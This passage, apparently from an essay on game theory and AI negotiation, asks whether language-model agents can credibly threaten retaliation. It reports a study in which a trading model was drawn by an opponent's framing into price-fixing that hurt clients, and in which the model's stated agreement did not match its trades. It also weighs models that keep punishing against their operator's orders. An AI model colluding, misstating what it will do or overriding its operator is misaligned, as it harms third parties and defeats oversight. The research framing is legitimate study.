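In this example, the operator is the party that has to be committed. The model's anger plays the same role as instructions given to an agent. Schelling discusses a buyer's agent whose board of directors has authorized him to pay $16,000 and not a cent more. The seller has to take this limit seriously if the board can't meet again for several months. An operator who can still edit the prompt is like a board that can meet at any time, so the opponent has less reason to believe the model's threat.

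Economists call it strategic delegation when a player hands its decisions to somebody whose instructions or incentives will make them bargain differently. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes how a player can commit itself by sending an agent with irreversible instructions. A language model with a locked prompt fits that description well, probably better than most human agents, because a human might disobey.

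Locking the prompt isn't enough to make the threat believable if the proposer can't see the prompt. The table shows the payoffs to the proposer and the operator, in that order, when the operator secretly picks a prompt that it can't change later.

| | Neutral prompt | Angry prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer offers 4 | 6, 4 | 6, 4 |
| Proposer offers 1 | 9, 1 | 0, 0 |

The angry prompt never earns the operator more than the neutral one, and it earns less if the offer is 1. An angry prompt and an offer of 4 form a Nash equilibrium, because neither side gains by changing its choice alone. But if there is any chance that the proposer offers 1, the operator does better by secretly choosing the neutral prompt. The proposer can work this out too, so it has little reason to believe the threat when it can't see the prompt.

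Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, similarly found that a hidden contract between a player and its agent can't serve as a commitment under certain conditions, including that the two share the same preferences over income and effort. When those conditions fail, as they typically do, terms that the player included for ordinary reasons, such as motivating the agent, can also serve as a commitment. Prompts might have a similar effect. An operator might tell a customer-service model never to accept abusive terms because this saves trouble in general, and opponents could reasonably guess that the instruction is there without reading it.

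Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, grant that the intuition against hidden delegation may be convincing, but caution that the formal analysis is less straightforward. Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, showed that hidden delegation can still help, depending on how likely the opponent is to observe it, whether the game repeats, and whether the agent receives instructions or incentives. In the pie of 10 example, suppose the proposer sees the locked prompt with probability v and offers 1 whenever it doesn't. An angry prompt earns the operator 4 when seen and nothing otherwise, or 4v on average. A neutral prompt always earns 1, so the angry prompt earns more if v is above one quarter. A proposer who follows this reasoning should then expect anger even when it can't see the prompt, and should offer 4.

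Keeping the instructions hidden could backfire. A proposer who bargains with an unknown language model might guess that it will accept a low offer. There is some support for that guess, because the three models that Kitadai and colleagues tested without personas accepted nearly any offer above a fifth of the total.

An operator could also promise to forfeit some amount if it changes the prompt mid-negotiation. In the example, editing gains the operator 1, so a forfeit of more than 1 would stop it. Schelling points out that the opponent can pay whoever holds such a promise to cancel it. Here the proposer would gain 9 from an acceptance, so it could easily afford to pay.

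Reputation may be more practical. Suppose the operator's model bargains with one proposer after another, each of whom knows how the earlier negotiations went, and there is always a probability q of another negotiation. If the operator gives in once, it gains 1 now, but later proposers offer 1 instead of 4. Refusing to edit pays if

1 ≤ 3 × q / (1 − q),

which holds when q is at least one quarter. A company that bargains thousands of times a day could easily meet this condition, provided that the outcomes are public. But then the opponent is relying on the company's interest in its reputation, and a completely calm model with the instruction "reject anything below 4" would do just as well as an angry one.

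An emotion written into a prompt is fairly pointless as a commitment device because the operator can remove it. Human anger is appealing as a commitment device partly because it can work between strangers who will never meet again. *Credible Threats* (2025) proposes that communicated threats work through frustration and anger, even where standard theory predicts no effect. A one-time opponent of a language model has no comparable protection if the operator changes its mind.

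### When the opponent can talk to the model

The opponent may also be able to change how the model behaves. In most real negotiations, the opponent's messages go into the same context as the prompt, and the model processes them before every decision. Locking and publishing the prompt wouldn't make the threat much more believable if the opponent's messages could stop the model from acting angry.

*A Push Down the Mountain* (Margolin, 2026) provides the closest evidence, though it measures collusion, not retaliation. Margolin had Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, act as a silver trader at Deutsche Bank in a simulation based on a real price-fixing lawsuit. The model was instructed to serve clients, manage risk and maximize profit. Over 46 dated chats, a trader at UBS sent it 58 messages, including six requests during trading to help push the silver price up or down. Helping could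 trigger the clients' stop-loss orders, which buy or sell automatically at a set price, and cost those clients money.

Only the wording around the requests changed. In the loss version, UBS added to its first request that both banks would be "underwater" if the price stayed up. The blame version also told the model that it was the one who had to change that. Each version ran for ten episodes, with 60 requests in total.

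| UBS's wording | Requests the model went along with |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 5% |
| Gain | 10% |
| Credit (gain plus praise) | 18% |
| Loss | 25% |
| Blame (loss plus responsibility) | 33% |

The difference between gain and neutral wording could easily be chance, but the other three differences were statistically significant. Margolin scored the trades, not why the model made them, so some may have been trades it would have made anyway.

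Most of the effect seems to have built up over the conversation. Margolin replaced parts of the history in saved decisions and measured the probability that the model's next order would favor UBS. With neutral wording throughout, the probability was 18%. Adding the loss, blame, gain or credit wording to only the latest request raised it to between 25% and 30%. Using such wording in the history but keeping the latest request neutral raised it to 41% on average. Those histories included the model's own replies, and in another test, replacing its replies with scripted agreement raised the probability by about 15 points. An opponent who gets a model to agree to small things early may therefore find the model easier to influence later.

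Messages from the model's own management had a different effect from UBS's messages. When management sent a memo about a recent loss and UBS's wording stayed neutral, the model traded about 19 times as much before the first chat of the day as it did with a neutral memo. But it complied with none of UBS's requests. When UBS also used loss wording, the model complied with 20% of them. So an operator who sets the mood in the prompt doesn't necessarily control how the model responds to the other side.

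Blame wording raised compliance with collusion by 28 percentage points. A model that is easy to draw into collusion isn't necessarily easy to talk out of retaliating, but an effect of that size could undermine a threat. If a proposer's messages lowered the chance of rejection by the same amount, from 60% to 32%, the proposer's expected payoff from offering 1 would rise from 3.6 to about 6.1. That is just above the 6 from a safe offer of 4, so the threat would no longer deter the low offer. If the model were otherwise certain to reject, the threat would still deter the low offer after a 28-point drop.

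The result may not extend to other models. Ministral 3 14B complied with 27% of requests under neutral wording and 13% to 33% under the other wordings. This shows no clear effect of wording, but the model played only five episodes with each one. Both models are also far weaker than the best ones of late 2026.

Margolin's results also suggest that a model's words don't reliably predict its next move. Under loss wording, Gemma agreed in words to 20 of the 60 requests but carried out only two of those, and it carried out 13 others without agreeing. A model could likewise threaten to reject an offer and then accept it.

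Schelling noted that a bargainer who is known to be unreachable has an advantage, because the other side's messages can't deter them. An operator could copy this by showing the responder only the number offered. The proposer then couldn't talk the responder out of retaliating, but this would also prevent any useful haggling.

### Do people think a model should punish?

If the opponent is a person, whether they believe the threat also depends on what they expect of language models. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) studied the related question of whether people consider it appropriate for a model to reject an offer on someone's behalf. They expected people to see models as tools that ought to accept any offer.

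About 1,500 Americans rated how socially appropriate it is to reject each possible split of $10. They earned a bonus if their rating of a randomly chosen split matched the most common one, so they had a reason to report the shared norm and not just their own taste. The scale runs from −1 (very inappropriate) to +1 (very appropriate). These are the approximate average ratings when the proposer was a person:

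| Offer rejected | Person rejects | Model rejects for a person |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| $1 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| $2 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| $3 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| $4 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| $5 | −0.36 | −0.31 |
| $10 | −0.58 | −0.59 |

The two sets of ratings didn't differ significantly overall (p = 0.171) or for any single offer after correction for multiple tests. People rated the model slightly lower for every offer from $0 to $3, so they may be a little stricter with models that punish stinginess. Still, they rated these rejections as more appropriate than not.

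People were more critical of models that divide money. In a separate experiment, about 1,150 people in Britain judged most splits in the dictator game, including an equal split, less appropriate when a model had chosen them on someone's behalf. Americans also found it more appropriate to reject offers of $6 or more if they came from a model, perhaps because the model was giving away its user's money.

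These ratings suggest a proposer has no strong reason to assume punishment is off limits for a model. But they don't measure how likely people think punishment is. Someone can think it appropriate to send back cold soup and still expect most diners to eat it. In the example with a pie of 10, only the proposer's estimate of p matters, and Niszczota and Antoniou didn't ask for one. They also didn't tell participants about the model's prompt or who could change it.

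A more direct experiment would pay people to predict how often a model rejects each offer and have them make real offers to it. Only some would see the prompt, and some would learn that the operator could edit it after seeing their offer. If people understand the commitment problem, their offers should be highest when they can see the prompt and the operator can't edit it.

### Would a trained disposition be harder to remove?

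A defender of machine threats could reply that all these problems come from putting the anger in the prompt. A tendency to retaliate learned in training would be in the model's weights, and an operator can't retrain a model between an offer and a reply. Opponents could also learn about the tendency in advance, because thousands of people use the same model and anyone could test how it responds to low offers.

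This reply has some force, but a model that retaliates by default is not enough. The operator could still prompt the model to accept any positive offer. Developers train models to follow such instructions, so the model would have to retaliate despite that training. Even then, the operator could switch to a more accommodating model as soon as a low offer arrived. The threat would be credible only if the operator could not switch models, or if all the available models had a similar disposition to retaliate.

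DeepSeek-V3 is probably the closest example so far of a model whose threat an opponent could believe, because it punished nearly every unfair split with or without a detailed persona. However, none of the personas in Liu and colleagues' game told it to let unfair splits go unpunished, so the results are weak evidence that it would keep punishing if a prompt ordered it not to.

To test this, researchers could first find a model that rejects low offers and accepts decent ones without any special prompt. After a low offer arrived, they would add an instruction to accept it, ranging from a mild hint to a flat order. If the model still rejected the offer more than one third of the time under the strongest order, the threat would remain credible in the example above. In another version, the proposer would spend a long conversation trying to persuade the model to accept, as UBS did with Gemma. Emotional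 conversations can also move a model away from its default character, so a model that resists a single instruction might still give in during a long conversation.

The last step would be to show these results to proposers and see whether they offer more, because a disposition to retaliate can't deter proposers who don't know about it, even if it survives every attempt to remove it.
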